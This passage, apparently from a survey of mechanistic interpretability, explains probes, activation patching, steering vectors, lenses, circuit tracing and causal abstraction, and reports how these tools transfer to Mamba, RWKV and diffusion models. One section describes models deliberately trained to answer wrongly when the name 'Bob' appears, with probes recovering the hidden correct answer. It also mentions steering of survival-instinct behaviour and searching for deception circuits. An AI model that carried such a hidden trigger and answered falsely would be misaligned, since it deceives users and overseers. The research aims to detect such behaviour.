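Most networks were built dense, so it would be convenient to find their parts afterwards. One method takes the size of each weight as the strength of a connection between neurons, and looks for clusters with strong connections inside and weak ones between them. The alarm's MLP has seven connections, all of strength 1. If we divide it as in the modular alarm, with smoke, heat and the two neurons that compute D in one cluster and test and the output in the other, five connections lie within the clusters and two between them.

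But we can change the clusters without changing what the network does. Suppose we divide all the weights going into the two D neurons by 10 and multiply those going out by 10. A ReLU's output scales with its input, so the network's output stays the same. The connections from these neurons to the output now have a strength of 10, while those from smoke and heat have a strength of 0.1, so a clustering method would move the neurons into the output's cluster. We can prevent this by first putting all neurons on a common scale. Even then, clustering only measures how strongly the parts are connected. It would find two clear clusters in the alarm with the hidden test signal, and we would still have to test what each one does.

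Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for smaller units. They approximate each weight matrix W by a product AB of two matrices that consist mostly of zeros. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. For a limited number of nonzero entries, their method tries to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

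over typical activations h, so that the approximation is most accurate for inputs that actually occur. Compared with transcoders that imitated the model equally well, it produced circuits with fewer connections and needed less than 1% as much data. But a unit with few connections doesn't necessarily have a job that people can describe.

Ordinary neurons may also be better units than people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse as circuits of sparse-autoencoder features. If so, researchers may not always need new units to find a small circuit, though they still have to work out what its neurons do.

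### The cost of a readable division

The approaches that people have tried on large models give them the least control over what the parts do:

| Approach | Largest model in these studies | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Experts chosen by a router | Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion weights, for descriptions of whole experts; at least Mixtral-8x7B, with about 47 billion, for tests of single neurons | Many experts have several unrelated jobs |
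| Few nonzero weights | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | 100 to 1,000 times the computation |
| Few active neurons | Five layers, trained on children's stories | Needs a wider network for the same performance |
| Splitting matrices after training | One matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, or all those in the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small | Approximates the original model |

Limiting the number of active neurons may be more efficient than limiting the number of weights. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that an MLP must be about 2.3 times as wide to perform as well with eight active neurons as with 64. They based this estimate on 35 small models, so it may not hold for large ones.

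Even small circuits take time to understand. Gao and colleagues interpreted three by hand, which took a researcher about a day each, and doubted that anyone could have traced two of them without knowing the task in advance. They don't expect weight-sparse models to become efficient enough to replace the most capable dense models. Instead, they propose building a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, in the hope that larger models contain similar circuits. They also suggest using bridges to study a large model on a narrow but important range of tasks, such as those involving deception. They acknowledge that both approaches may be limited because capable models may do some things in ways that have no simple description, even if the models have few connections.

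## Reading the inside of a network, and which tools carry over between architectures

Developers train most networks without trying to make their parts readable, so researchers need tools that can interpret networks after training. They built many of these tools for transformers. Some rely only on activations, which every neural network has, and others rely on a particular feature of the transformer. Knowing what a tool relies on should therefore let researchers predict whether it will work on another architecture.

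### How the tools work

A probe is a small model, usually linear, trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. In the alarm network that stores the mixtures u and v, a probe can recover D ("smoke or heat") exactly, because D = (u + v)/√2. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. For example, a probe could use u to count how many of the two conditions D and test are true, although the output neuron gives u a weight of 0.

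Activation patching tests whether the network uses an activation. Researchers run the network on two inputs, copy an activation from the first run into the second, and let everything downstream respond. Suppose there is smoke in the first run, so u and v are both 0.71, and nothing is on in the second, so both are 0. Copying v into the second run makes the alarm sound, while copying u changes nothing. Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, measure the effect as

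(p_patched − p_second) / (p_first − p_second),

where p is the probability of the first run's answer. This is 1 for v and 0 for u. The result depends on the pair of inputs. If test mode had been on in both runs, the alarm would have stayed silent whatever we copied. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) therefore warns that patching shows a causal contribution in one particular set-up, not the model's whole algorithm. A related method for transformers, attention knock-out, cuts the connection between two positions by blocking the attention from one to the other.

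Researchers use steering vectors to change a network's behaviour rather than diagnose it. They average the activations over examples of a behaviour, subtract the average over examples of the opposite, and add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the network runs. In the mixed alarm network, the difference between the average activations with and without a detector on is (0.71, 0.71), provided test mode is on equally often in both groups. Adding this vector when nothing is on makes the alarm sound. Adding it when there is already smoke produces an output of 2, which never occurs in normal use, so steering can push a network outside its usual range.

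Lenses decode what a network would predict if it stopped early. They use the residual stream h_ℓ at layer ℓ, the running total that each layer adds to. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, give the formulas for two of them:

- logit lens: LayerNorm[h_ℓ] · W_U
- tuned lens: LayerNorm[A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ] · W_U

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and W_U is the model's final matrix, which turns a vector into a score for each possible next token. The logit lens skips the remaining layers. The tuned lens first applies a correction, A_ℓ and b_ℓ, trained to make each layer's prediction resemble the final layer's.

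Circuit tracing looks for the steps that led to an output. Researchers replace each MLP with a transcoder, whose features are easier to describe than neurons, and freeze the attention weights and the rescaling at their values for one input. For a fixed set of active features, the rest of the computation is then linear, so the influence of an earlier feature on a later one is

z · (g · f),

where z is the earlier feature's activation, f is the direction it writes to the residual stream, and g is how strongly the later feature responds to each coordinate. The influences add up exactly, apart from a constant. If a transcoder outputs 0.9 where the MLP outputs 1, the missing 0.1 enters the graph as a separate error. Because the attention weights are frozen, the graph doesn't explain why the model attended to one position rather than another.

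| Tool | What it relies on | Where it should work |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, and examples with known answers | Any neural network |
| Activation patching | Activations that researchers can overwrite, and two inputs whose parts correspond | Any neural network |
| Attention knock-out | A separate connection between each pair of positions | Transformers |
| Steering vector | A direction that corresponds to the behaviour | Any network that has learned such a direction |
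| Lens | A running total that every layer adds to | Any network with a residual stream |
| Circuit tracing | MLPs to replace, and a remainder that is linear once frozen | Transformers of all kinds, and other networks after changes |

### Steering, lenses and probes in recurrent networks

Paulo and colleagues checked three of these predictions on Mamba and RWKV, which both carry a hidden state forward instead of attending to earlier positions. Researchers studied such networks long before transformers existed. Barez and colleagues mention that in 1991 Elman traced the hidden states of a small recurrent network as it read sentences.

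Paulo and colleagues tested steering with multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as whether a model consents to being changed. In a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights, the most that steering changed the probability of a behaviour was 0.15, for survival instinct. In BTLM, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text, the largest change was 0.2, for hallucination. Steering barely affected sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in either model. At around 7 billion weights, RWKV responded less than the transformer Llama 2 for some behaviours, but more consistently.

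They also added steering vectors to the hidden state. Using the contrast between "Use French" and "Write in English", they got RWKV to answer in French when asked in English for a story about dogs. Steering both the state and the residual stream had only slightly more effect than steering just one, perhaps because changing the residual stream already changes the state.

The lenses worked on Mamba and RWKV as predicted, since both architectures have a residual stream. In three Mamba models and one RWKV model, the tuned lens predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and its predictions improved steadily with depth, as in transformers. In Mamba's first layers, however, the lenses returned the input tokens. Mamba uses the same matrix to encode input tokens and decode its output, so researchers could mistake a trace of the input for an early prediction. The idea behind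 the tuned lens came partly from probes on convolutional image classifiers, so it had already moved from one architecture to another.

The researchers tested whether probes can detect the right answer inside a model that gives a wrong one. They trained models to answer incorrectly whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They made 11 versions of each model, each for a different yes-or-no task. They then trained probes on easy questions with "Alice" and tested them on hard questions with "Bob". The score is the chance that a probe ranks a case where the right answer is "yes" above one where it is "no", so guessing gives 0.5.

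| Type of probe | Mamba | Transformer (BTLM) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference between averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 0.71 | 0.70 |

The probes recovered correct answers that the models' outputs contradicted, and did slightly better on Mamba. A detector that used the probes to tell "Bob" questions from "Alice" questions did slightly better on the transformer. Only one model of each kind was tested, so these small differences may not be due to the architecture. On two of the arithmetic tasks, the probes were on average no better than guessing for either model. Overall, the tools carried over to Mamba, and steering and lenses also carried over to RWKV, but they didn't always work well.

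### Facts in Mamba

Sharma and colleagues used patching to find where a Mamba model with 2.8 billion weights retrieves facts, and compared it with Pythia, a transformer of the same size. For example, they ran Mamba on "Michael Jordan professionally played" and "Pelé professionally played", then copied activations from the first run into the second to see which ones changed the model's answer from "soccer" to "basketball". Across 400 facts, the important activations were in early and middle layers at the last token of the name, and in later layers at the end of the prompt. Earlier work had found the same pattern in transformers.

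Components had less distinct roles in Mamba than in transformers. A transformer's MLPs have strong effects at the end of the name but not at the end of the prompt, and no component of Mamba showed that pattern. This makes it harder to decide where to edit a fact in Mamba. In transformers, researchers usually change an MLP.

The editing method treats a weight matrix W as a memory that turns a key k, the vector for a subject, into a value v, which encodes facts about it. To store a new value v*, we can add a matrix of the simplest possible kind, a column times a row:

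W_new = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W_new by k gives exactly v*, and any key at right angles to k keeps its old value. The full method also includes steps to protect other facts with similar keys. Mamba has no MLPs, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing each of three other matrices in every layer, using 2,000 false facts. A good edit also had to work for rephrased prompts and leave related facts unchanged. Edits to all three matrices worked in a range of early and middle layers, and edits to the matrix that produces a layer's output worked best. The patching results had suggested that another matrix, which controls a gate, might be the right one to edit, but edits there suddenly became less effective at some layers. The place where patching shows that information matters may therefore not be the best place to change it.

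They also tested whether a linear formula could replace the computation that turns the vector for a name into a fact about it. Formulas based on five examples per relation gave the right answer more than half the time for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 in Pythia. Both models had trouble with relations that have many possible answers. In both architectures, therefore, the assumption that the network retrieves facts linearly holds for only some facts.

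Attention knock-out didn't transfer to Mamba in its original form. In a transformer, researchers can stop position 7 from using position 3 and leave everything else connected. Mamba has no separate connection between two positions to cut, because it combines neighbouring tokens, applies a nonlinear function, and adds the result to a state that already contains earlier tokens. Sharma and colleagues could only stop a token from influencing all later positions at once. This still showed that the model moves information about the name in both early and late layers, but they could not isolate the role of the final position because the intervention also affected the positions in between.

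### Names in Mamba

One of the best-known transformer circuits completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) describes the two main kinds of attention head that researchers found in GPT-2 small. Name-mover heads produce the right answer, Mary, and other heads suppress the wrong one, John. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) adds that some other heads counteract the name movers, making the right name less likely.

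Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, looked for the corresponding circuit in a 48-layer Mamba model, using sentences with three names. Patching and removal both pointed to layer 39. A convolution there combines each token with the ones just before it, which moves the information about each name one position forward. Layer 39 then supplies the last position with the information the model needs to answer. To test whether layer 39 represents names as directions that can be added and subtracted, they computed an average vector for each name, subtracted the one for the name in the sentence and added the one for another name. The model's preference switched to the new name more than 95% of the time.

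The vectors for the first three names in a sentence were interchangeable with each other, but not with those for the repeated names in the second half. Some earlier layer must therefore have already marked the repetitions, but the researchers did not find out how. They also did not explain why the model shifts the names or what the layers after 39 do.

Patching every connection separately takes a run of the model for each one. Because such methods scale poorly, researchers have turned to gradients (*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, 2026). They estimate a patch's effect by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient. The estimate can be wrong when a neuron is switched off. In the alarm network, if test mode is on and there is no smoke or heat, v is −0.71 and its gradient is 0, so the estimated effect of copying in v = 0.71 is 0, although the alarm would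 sound. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso reduced this problem by averaging the gradient over several partial patches. In the alarm, this comes close to the true effect because the neuron switches on halfway. Their search again picked out layer 39, but like other automatic searches, it found connections without explaining what they do.

Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish between transferring methods and transferring conclusions. Patching works on both transformers and Mamba, but that doesn't mean they contain the same circuits. Both do seem to locate facts at the end of a name. Sharma and colleagues suggest a reason unrelated to architecture: a model that reads from left to right can first recognise a name at its last token, so that is a useful place to retrieve facts about it. GPT-2's name-mover heads, however, have no exact counterpart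 in Mamba, which has no attention heads.

### Matrix memories and image generators

Many newer language models are hybrids, with both attention and recurrent layers. In some, the recurrent layers' hidden state is a matrix, and each token adds the product of a column and a row to it. For example, the column (1, 0) and the row (2, 3) add 2 and 3 to the first row of the matrix and nothing to the second. A sparse autoencoder trained on the residual stream learns vectors, which can't replace these matrix updates. An autoencoder trained on the whole matrix, flattened into a long vector, can learn patterns that no single token could add.

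Young (2026), in *WriteSAE*, therefore built an autoencoder whose features are also a column times a row. To test it on Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small hybrid, Young replaced a token's addition with the most active feature and measured how much the final predictions changed. In 92.4% of 4,851 cases, they changed less than when Young removed the addition without replacing it. For Mamba-2, a recurrent model with a different update rule, the figure was 88.1%.

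Beating deletion is a fairly easy test. In one of the three layers tested in Qwen, the median disruption from replacement was still about 73% of that from deletion, and in the best layer it was 37%. Young also reports that, with the same training method, replacement did no better than chance in a Qwen model with 4 billion weights. Two autoencoders trained from different random starts shared less than 1% of their features. The experiment shows that researchers can rebuild a feature dictionary to fit a recurrent state, but it doesn't yet show that this works reliably in larger models.

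Circuit tracing has moved to image generators with fewer changes, because many of these are transformers too. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) studied FLUX.1, which processes the prompt and the image separately in its early layers and connects them through attention. The researchers needed separate transcoders for text and image, and had to give each one the current step number. Without the step number, the text transcoders had twice the error or needed several times as many active features.

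Their graphs showed the influence on image features shifting from the prompt to the image itself over the steps, as other researchers had found. To test the graphs, they changed features in them and had people judge the resulting images without being told which had been altered. When the goal was to correct a colour the model tended to give an object, changing features chosen from a graph worked more often than changing the target feature alone. It also destroyed the object less often than changing features chosen because they were active at the same time.

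Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, not a whole image. A typical graph for an image feature has about 10,000 nodes before simplification. Mazur and colleagues left out the 38 later layers that combine text and image. They built about 150 graphs and followed up those that suggested a testable explanation, so we can't infer from their successful examples how often a graph is right.

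Barez and colleagues point out that the replacement model used in this kind of circuit tracing may reach the same outputs as the original by different steps, and may contain circuits that the original lacks. Failing to find a deception circuit in the replacement would therefore not show that the original has none. Mazur and colleagues' interventions reduce this concern only partly because, although they kept the original model everywhere else, they used the transcoder to compute the layer they were changing.

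The evidence for convolutional networks is older and more uneven. Researchers first developed the idea of circuits on a convolutional image classifier, and Mazur and colleagues cite work that found editing directions and steerable features in U-Nets, a convolutional design for diffusion models. But Barez and colleagues say that few large studies have yet examined superposition or circuits in modern convolutional networks, and that transfer to recurrent and vision-language models has had varying success.

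Some other tools could plausibly carry over, but researchers would need new methods to apply them. Circuit tracing for Mamba would have to replace something other than MLPs and freeze the matrices that update the model's state, as one version of relevance propagation already does. Diffusion models for text fill in several tokens at once, so researchers can't simply measure how a patch changes the next token. In mixture-of-experts models, patching works, but a patch can also change which experts run.

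### The same tools on rules and causal models

Patching resembles an operation that causal models allow by design, and Ensign and Garriga-Alonso say causal inference inspired their removal experiments. In the alarm's structural causal model, we can take smoke = 1 from a run with burnt toast and set it in a run where nothing is burning. The alarm sounds, and the equations show which other variables respond. A rule list that mentions only its inputs has no intermediate values to patch, so we can only change its inputs. If the list also defines an intermediate result such as "smoke or heat", we can set that too.

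Probes reveal little in these models, because anyone can read the value of a variable such as smoke directly. A feature dictionary could even make the models harder to understand, because its sparsity penalty can merge variables that often occur together, as with the "breakfast" feature that combined toast and a hot oven.

Steering also makes little sense for rules with yes-or-no inputs. Over the eight possible cases, subtracting each input's average when the alarm is silent from its average when the alarm sounds gives 0.27 for smoke, 0.27 for heat and −0.8 for test. We can add these numbers to the perceptron's inputs, but the rule list has no rule for fractional inputs. In a causal model with continuous variables, adding a constant to the temperature would be a meaningful intervention.

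We can apply a similar lens to a decision tree by computing, at each branching point, the average output for all the inputs that reach it. When only the heat input is on, the average starts at 3/8, rises to 3/4 after the check for test mode, falls to 1/2 after the check for smoke, and ends at 1 after the check for heat. Models that add up many trees in sequence are even more like a residual stream, because each tree adds to a running total that we can read at any point.

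The tools could become useful again for a large causal model learned from data. If the model has thousands of unnamed variables, a probe trained on kitchens with and without smoke could help find the ones that track smoke, just as it would in a network. This is plausible but has not been demonstrated, and being able to set any variable would not be enough by itself. Suppose the learned variables are the mixtures u and v, both at 0.71 because there is smoke and test mode is off. Setting u to 0 makes D equal to 0.5 and test equal to −0.5, which is impossible in any kitchen. To intervene on smoke or heat alone, someone would first have to find the direction that represents it.

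## When a network can be said to implement a rule or a causal model

The alarm's mixed network stores u and v, and neither neuron stands for D, "smoke or heat". But we made it from a network that first combines the detectors and then checks test mode, so it should still work that way in some sense. Matching outputs can't be the criterion for this, because the rule list and the perceptron also give the same outputs.

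Causal abstraction is a stricter criterion. It treats the algorithm and the network as two causal models and requires them to respond in matching ways to matching interventions. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write this as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)),

where L is the network, H is the algorithm and i is an intervention on the network. The function τ translates the network's activations into values of the algorithm's variables, and ω translates interventions. We can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or we can translate the intervention first and run the algorithm. Both routes must lead to the same values.

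In the simplest version, constructive abstraction, each variable of the algorithm has its own group of neurons. For example, one network receives two pairs of items and decides whether both pairs match or both differ. Two of its neurons compute relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁), where x₁ and x₂ are the items in the first pair. The two outputs are equal only when these items match, so together the neurons represent the variable "the first pair matches".

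### Swapping one value between two runs

An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. We run the algorithm on the base but give one variable the value it has for the source. Then we run the network on the base, replace the corresponding activations with those from the source, and compare the network's output with the algorithm's. The swap in the network is activation patching, with the algorithm's output serving as a prediction of the network's.

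For the alarm, the algorithm is D := smoke or heat, followed by alarm := D and not test. Suppose the base input has only test mode on and the source input has only smoke. The algorithm predicts that setting D to 1 in the base will leave the alarm silent, because test mode is still on. In the mixed network, u is 0.71 in both runs, while v is −0.71 in the base and 0.71 in the source. Copying u from the source into the base changes nothing, so the alarm stays silent as predicted, but copying v wrongly makes it sound.

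That is not enough to show that u stands for D. When nothing is on in the base, the algorithm predicts that setting D to 1 will sound the alarm, but copying u leaves it silent, as in the earlier patching example.

To swap D itself, we have to change u and v together. D = (u + v)/√2 and test = (u − v)/√2, so we take D from the source, keep test from the base, and convert back to u and v. For the first base, this gives u = 1.41 and v = 0, and the alarm stays silent. For the second, it gives u = v = 0.71, and the alarm sounds. Both results are right, so D corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, not to a single neuron.

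Interchange-intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. The alarm has eight possible inputs, so there are 64 pairs of base and source. In 12 of these pairs, swapping D should change the output.

| What we copy from the source | Right in all 64 pairs | Right in the 12 pairs where the output should change |
|---|---|---|
| u | 52 | 0 |
| v | 40 | 9 |
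| u and v | 40 | 9 |
| The direction for D | 64 | 12 |

Copying u is right in 81% of pairs, although the output neuron gives u a weight of 0. The copy does nothing, which is usually correct because most swaps of D shouldn't change the output. A high accuracy therefore means little without a baseline. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ask whether an algorithm that matches 70% of swaps is mostly right or could be completely misleading, as the 81% is in this small case.

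Swaps can also show that a network does not implement an algorithm. We can write the alarm's rule list as a causal model with a variable R for whether the smoke rule applies:

- R := smoke and not test
- alarm := R or (heat and not test)

If every input is off in the base run, taking R from a run with only smoke should make the alarm sound, and taking it from a run with only heat should not. But the MLP's first step adds smoke and heat, so these two runs have identical activations in every hidden layer, and copying any of those activations from either run must give the same result. The MLP therefore doesn't implement the rule list, even though the two give the same output on every input.

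### Learning which direction to swap

We knew the direction for D because we had mixed the neurons ourselves. For a trained network, researchers use distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in 2023 in the paper with the network rotated by 20 degrees. They first choose an algorithm, one of its variables, a place in the network and a number of dimensions k. A swap then changes the base's activations h_b to

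h_new = h_b + R Rᵀ (h_s − h_b),

where h_s are the source's activations and the k columns of R are directions of length 1 at right angles to each other. For D in the mixed alarm, R is the single column (0.71, 0.71). With test mode as the base and smoke as the source, h_s − h_b is (0, 1.41), and the formula gives (1.41, 0) as before.

The search starts with arbitrary directions. It repeatedly swaps activations between pairs of inputs, compares the network's output with the algorithm's prediction, and adjusts R by gradient descent to reduce the difference. The network's weights never change. Each search covers only one place in the network, and *PLOT* (2026) points out that finding the right place can require repeating the search at many places.

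Geiger, Wu and colleagues tested the method on a network trained on the task with two pairs of items. They reported that no grouping of its neurons matched the two-step algorithm, which checks each pair and then compares the answers, but that the algorithm matched after a rotation. In the same year, Wu and others applied the method to the language model Alpaca, using the task of determining whether an amount of money lay between two prices. They reported a match with a causal model that has one yes-or-no variable for each price.

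Pîslar and colleagues used the method to follow a calculation through the layers of GPT-2 small, which they had trained to add three numbers from 1 to 10. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately. By layer 11, they could only swap the total. In between, no partial sum fitted perfectly, but the sum of the first two numbers fitted better than that of any other pair. This is probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use the third number while processing the second.

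One algorithm in that experiment matched GPT-2 perfectly at every layer, including the early ones where GPT-2 had not added anything yet. The algorithm's only intermediate variable was the final total. Copying everything relevant from the source gives the source's answer, so we can't learn from this match how the network adds. A match is informative only if the algorithm specifies intermediate steps.

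### Maps that can match any algorithm

The formula for the swap assumes that each variable lies along fixed directions. Interpretability research widely relies on this assumption, called the linear representation hypothesis. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) notes that sparse autoencoders and principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main directions in data, also produce linear features. Geiger and colleagues list successful applications to arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall and grammar, among others. As an exception, they describe small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks stored a symbol's identity in a vector's direction and its position in the vector's length, so the same symbol at different positions lay along one line. In 2025 they knew of no pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable non-linearly.

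Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires directions, however. A more general alignment map φ can be any function that converts the activations into an equally long list of new values and can be reversed. We convert the activations of both runs, swap some of the new values, and convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if φ can be any such function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that meets five conditions:

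- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The construction works roughly like a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations, so φ can give each input its own code. Swapping part of one code into another creates a combination that belongs to no real input. φ can convert this combination back into any activations, including ones that lead to the output the algorithm predicts. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to be able to produce each output.

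The alarm's MLP doesn't meet the second condition, because smoke alone and heat alone look the same after the first step, so no map could make it match the rule list. Transformers probably meet the condition. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, if we ignore rounding.

In their experiments, they found such maps even for networks that can't do the task. They used sentences like the earlier one about John, Mary and the drink. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is named first or second. Among the Pythia language models they tested, only those with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. With a flexible map, the algorithm matched models of every size, with 100% accuracy even when the weights were random. A model with random weights can't be computing who gives what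 to whom, so the map must have supplied that step.

Flexible maps also erased information that simpler maps had provided. On the task with two pairs of items, rotations matched well in the first layers of a small network and much worse in the third, which suggested where the network compares the items. Flexible maps matched almost perfectly in every layer. The exception was an algorithm that copies the first item into a variable, whose accuracy stayed at about 50% under every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their map was too small for this algorithm.

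For the Pythia model with 410 million weights, the accuracy of linear maps rose during training, roughly in step with the model's performance, while the largest flexible map was nearly perfect from the start. This seems to favour linear maps, and Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards that reading but can't justify it formally. They call this a dilemma, since linear maps may miss variables that a network stores in other ways, and unrestricted maps find variables that aren't there.

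### Linear maps that connect unrelated directions

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids the 2025 theorem, but *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a linear map can create a causal connection that the network lacks. To do this, the map needs one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that changes the output.

For example, we could add a neuron w to the mixed alarm that is 0.71 when the kitchen light is on and −0.71 when it is off. It has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the alarm. In a quiet kitchen, v is 0. Suppose somebody claims that the light controls the alarm and swaps along the direction halfway between w and v. With the light off in the base and on in the source, the runs differ by 1.41 in w and 0 in v. The swap adds 0.71 to both neurons, so w becomes 0, v becomes 0.71, and the alarm sounds. With the light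 on in the base and off in the source, v becomes −0.71 and the alarm stays silent.

The light now appears to switch the alarm on and off. Turning on the light without a swap can show that it doesn't, but this kind of mistake is harder to notice when the false algorithm gives the right outputs. Sutter and colleagues studied one example of each kind.

The obviously false algorithm was a grammar rule that pairs "the man" with "is" and "the woman" with "are". Neither English speakers nor Pythia-1b follow this rule, but the researchers found a map under which swapping the subject's gender shifted the model's relative probabilities of singular and plural verbs.

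The plausible algorithm was to add the digits and carry a one to the tens when the last digits total more than 9, as in 27 + 64 = 91. If a network works this way, replacing its "carry" variable for that sum with the one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should lower the answer to 81. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights solves over 99% of such problems. Rotations alone could not locate its carry variable, but a rotation followed by a linear adjustment in two dimensions could, and swapping the variable between problems then worked well.

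Three further results suggest that the model doesn't use what the map found:

- The two dimensions contained one direction that separated problems with and without a carry, and another, at right angles to it, that changed the answer by ten. For ordinary agreement between subject and verb, which the model does handle, the two directions could be aligned.
- Removing both dimensions lowered the accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%.
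- The same information about carrying could also be made to change the answer by amounts other than ten.

The second result is weaker than it looks. Removing random pairs of dimensions left the accuracy at 99.12%, so the chosen pair may have mattered slightly. Language models can also partly compensate for missing components. The third result is stronger evidence, because if the model used this direction to carry a one, there would be no reason for the direction to work equally well for other amounts.

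In 2024, Makelov and others described a related case, in which a swap combines a direction that has no effect on the output with a dormant one that ordinary inputs don't activate. They called the results illusions. Wu and others replied that a real variable can overlap with directions that later layers ignore, so using such directions doesn't prove that an explanation is false. Sutter and colleagues accept that point but consider the combination unfaithful whenever the two directions have separate roles in the model. They don't fully define "separate", but they give conditions that they think are normally sufficient, such as the two directions concerning unrelated properties of the text.

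### Many explanations of one small network

The objections so far concern false matches, but there can also be many equally good matches. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained an MLP to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The MLP had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could search it far more thoroughly than a language model.

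In one experiment, researchers first looked for circuits and then for interpretations of them. A circuit counted as perfect if it gave the right answer for all the test data after the rest of the network was removed. An interpretation assigned a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", to each neuron in the circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They then started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' variables under interchange interventions. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 different ways.

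Increasing each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to match an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. No network had just one circuit interpretation, and fewer than 2% had just one match. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once lowered the numbers, up to about four gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, a search of just the last few layers found 3,209 circuits.

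These counts include explanations that differ only in where they place the same algorithm. The test for circuits is also lenient, because a circuit only has to work by itself. Drori's experiments with pruned models showed that such a circuit can solve the task differently from the full network, so a stricter test would probably reject many of the 85. It would not reduce the 159 matches, which had already passed every interchange intervention. Nobody has made a comparable count for a language model, because there are too many possibilities to list. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that the problem might be smaller in language models, but think that anyone who believes this should show why.

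### Narrower maps, new inputs and weaker claims

One reply is to allow only certain maps. Under Geiger and colleagues' definition, a network implements an algorithm only relative to a chosen class of maps, and they use a small circuit to show why the choice matters. Like the network above, the circuit receives two pairs of items. It computes the final answer in one step from all four items, and it also records whether the first pair matches but never uses this record. We can calculate whether the second pair matches from the final answer and the record, so a change of variables turns the circuit into one that checks each pair and then compares the results. However, setting "the first pair matches" in the new description requires replacing the function that computes the final answer in the original circuit. Geiger and colleagues ask whether we would want to say that this circuit implements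 the two-step algorithm.

Rotations are the strictest of the maps that researchers commonly learn, and in the addition experiment they did not find the false carry variable. But Sutter and colleagues prove that, under stronger conditions, rotations can also create false connections, as in the kitchen light example. Rotations would also miss variables like those the recurrent network encoded in a vector's length. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) instead starts with a known abstraction and works out which changes of representation are guaranteed to preserve it. This may eventually help researchers choose a class of maps for better reasons than convenience.

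A second reply is to test the map on new inputs, because a lookup table contains nothing about inputs that weren't used to build it. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. But their flexible maps did generalise to new sentences of the same kind as the training sentences, even for models with random weights, so a good test has to change something that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, such as the names. The false carry variable also passed on new addition problems, so generalisation doesn't rule out every false match.

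Some researchers would accept that several explanations can be right. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which contain different quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues consider accepting several explanations reasonable for someone who only wants to predict or control a network. It is less satisfying for someone who wants to know whether the network computes one answer before another, because the explanations differ on that point.

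Pîslar and colleagues make weaker claims instead. They divide the inputs among several algorithms and assign the rest to a trivial algorithm, which has no informative steps. They measure the strength of the combined explanation by the share of inputs assigned to a non-trivial algorithm. In one experiment, GPT-2 small evaluated logical expressions with 64 possible inputs. When they required every swap to succeed, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while some combinations covered 75% or 88%. When they accepted 80% accuracy, single algorithms covered all inputs, as combinations did.

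The combination could accurately describe a network that uses different methods for different inputs. But the researchers assigned inputs to algorithms according to which swaps had succeeded, so some of the improvement may come from grouping the successful cases together. The combination would be more convincing if someone could state in advance which inputs belong to which algorithm, for example that GPT-2 adds small numbers in a different order from large ones.

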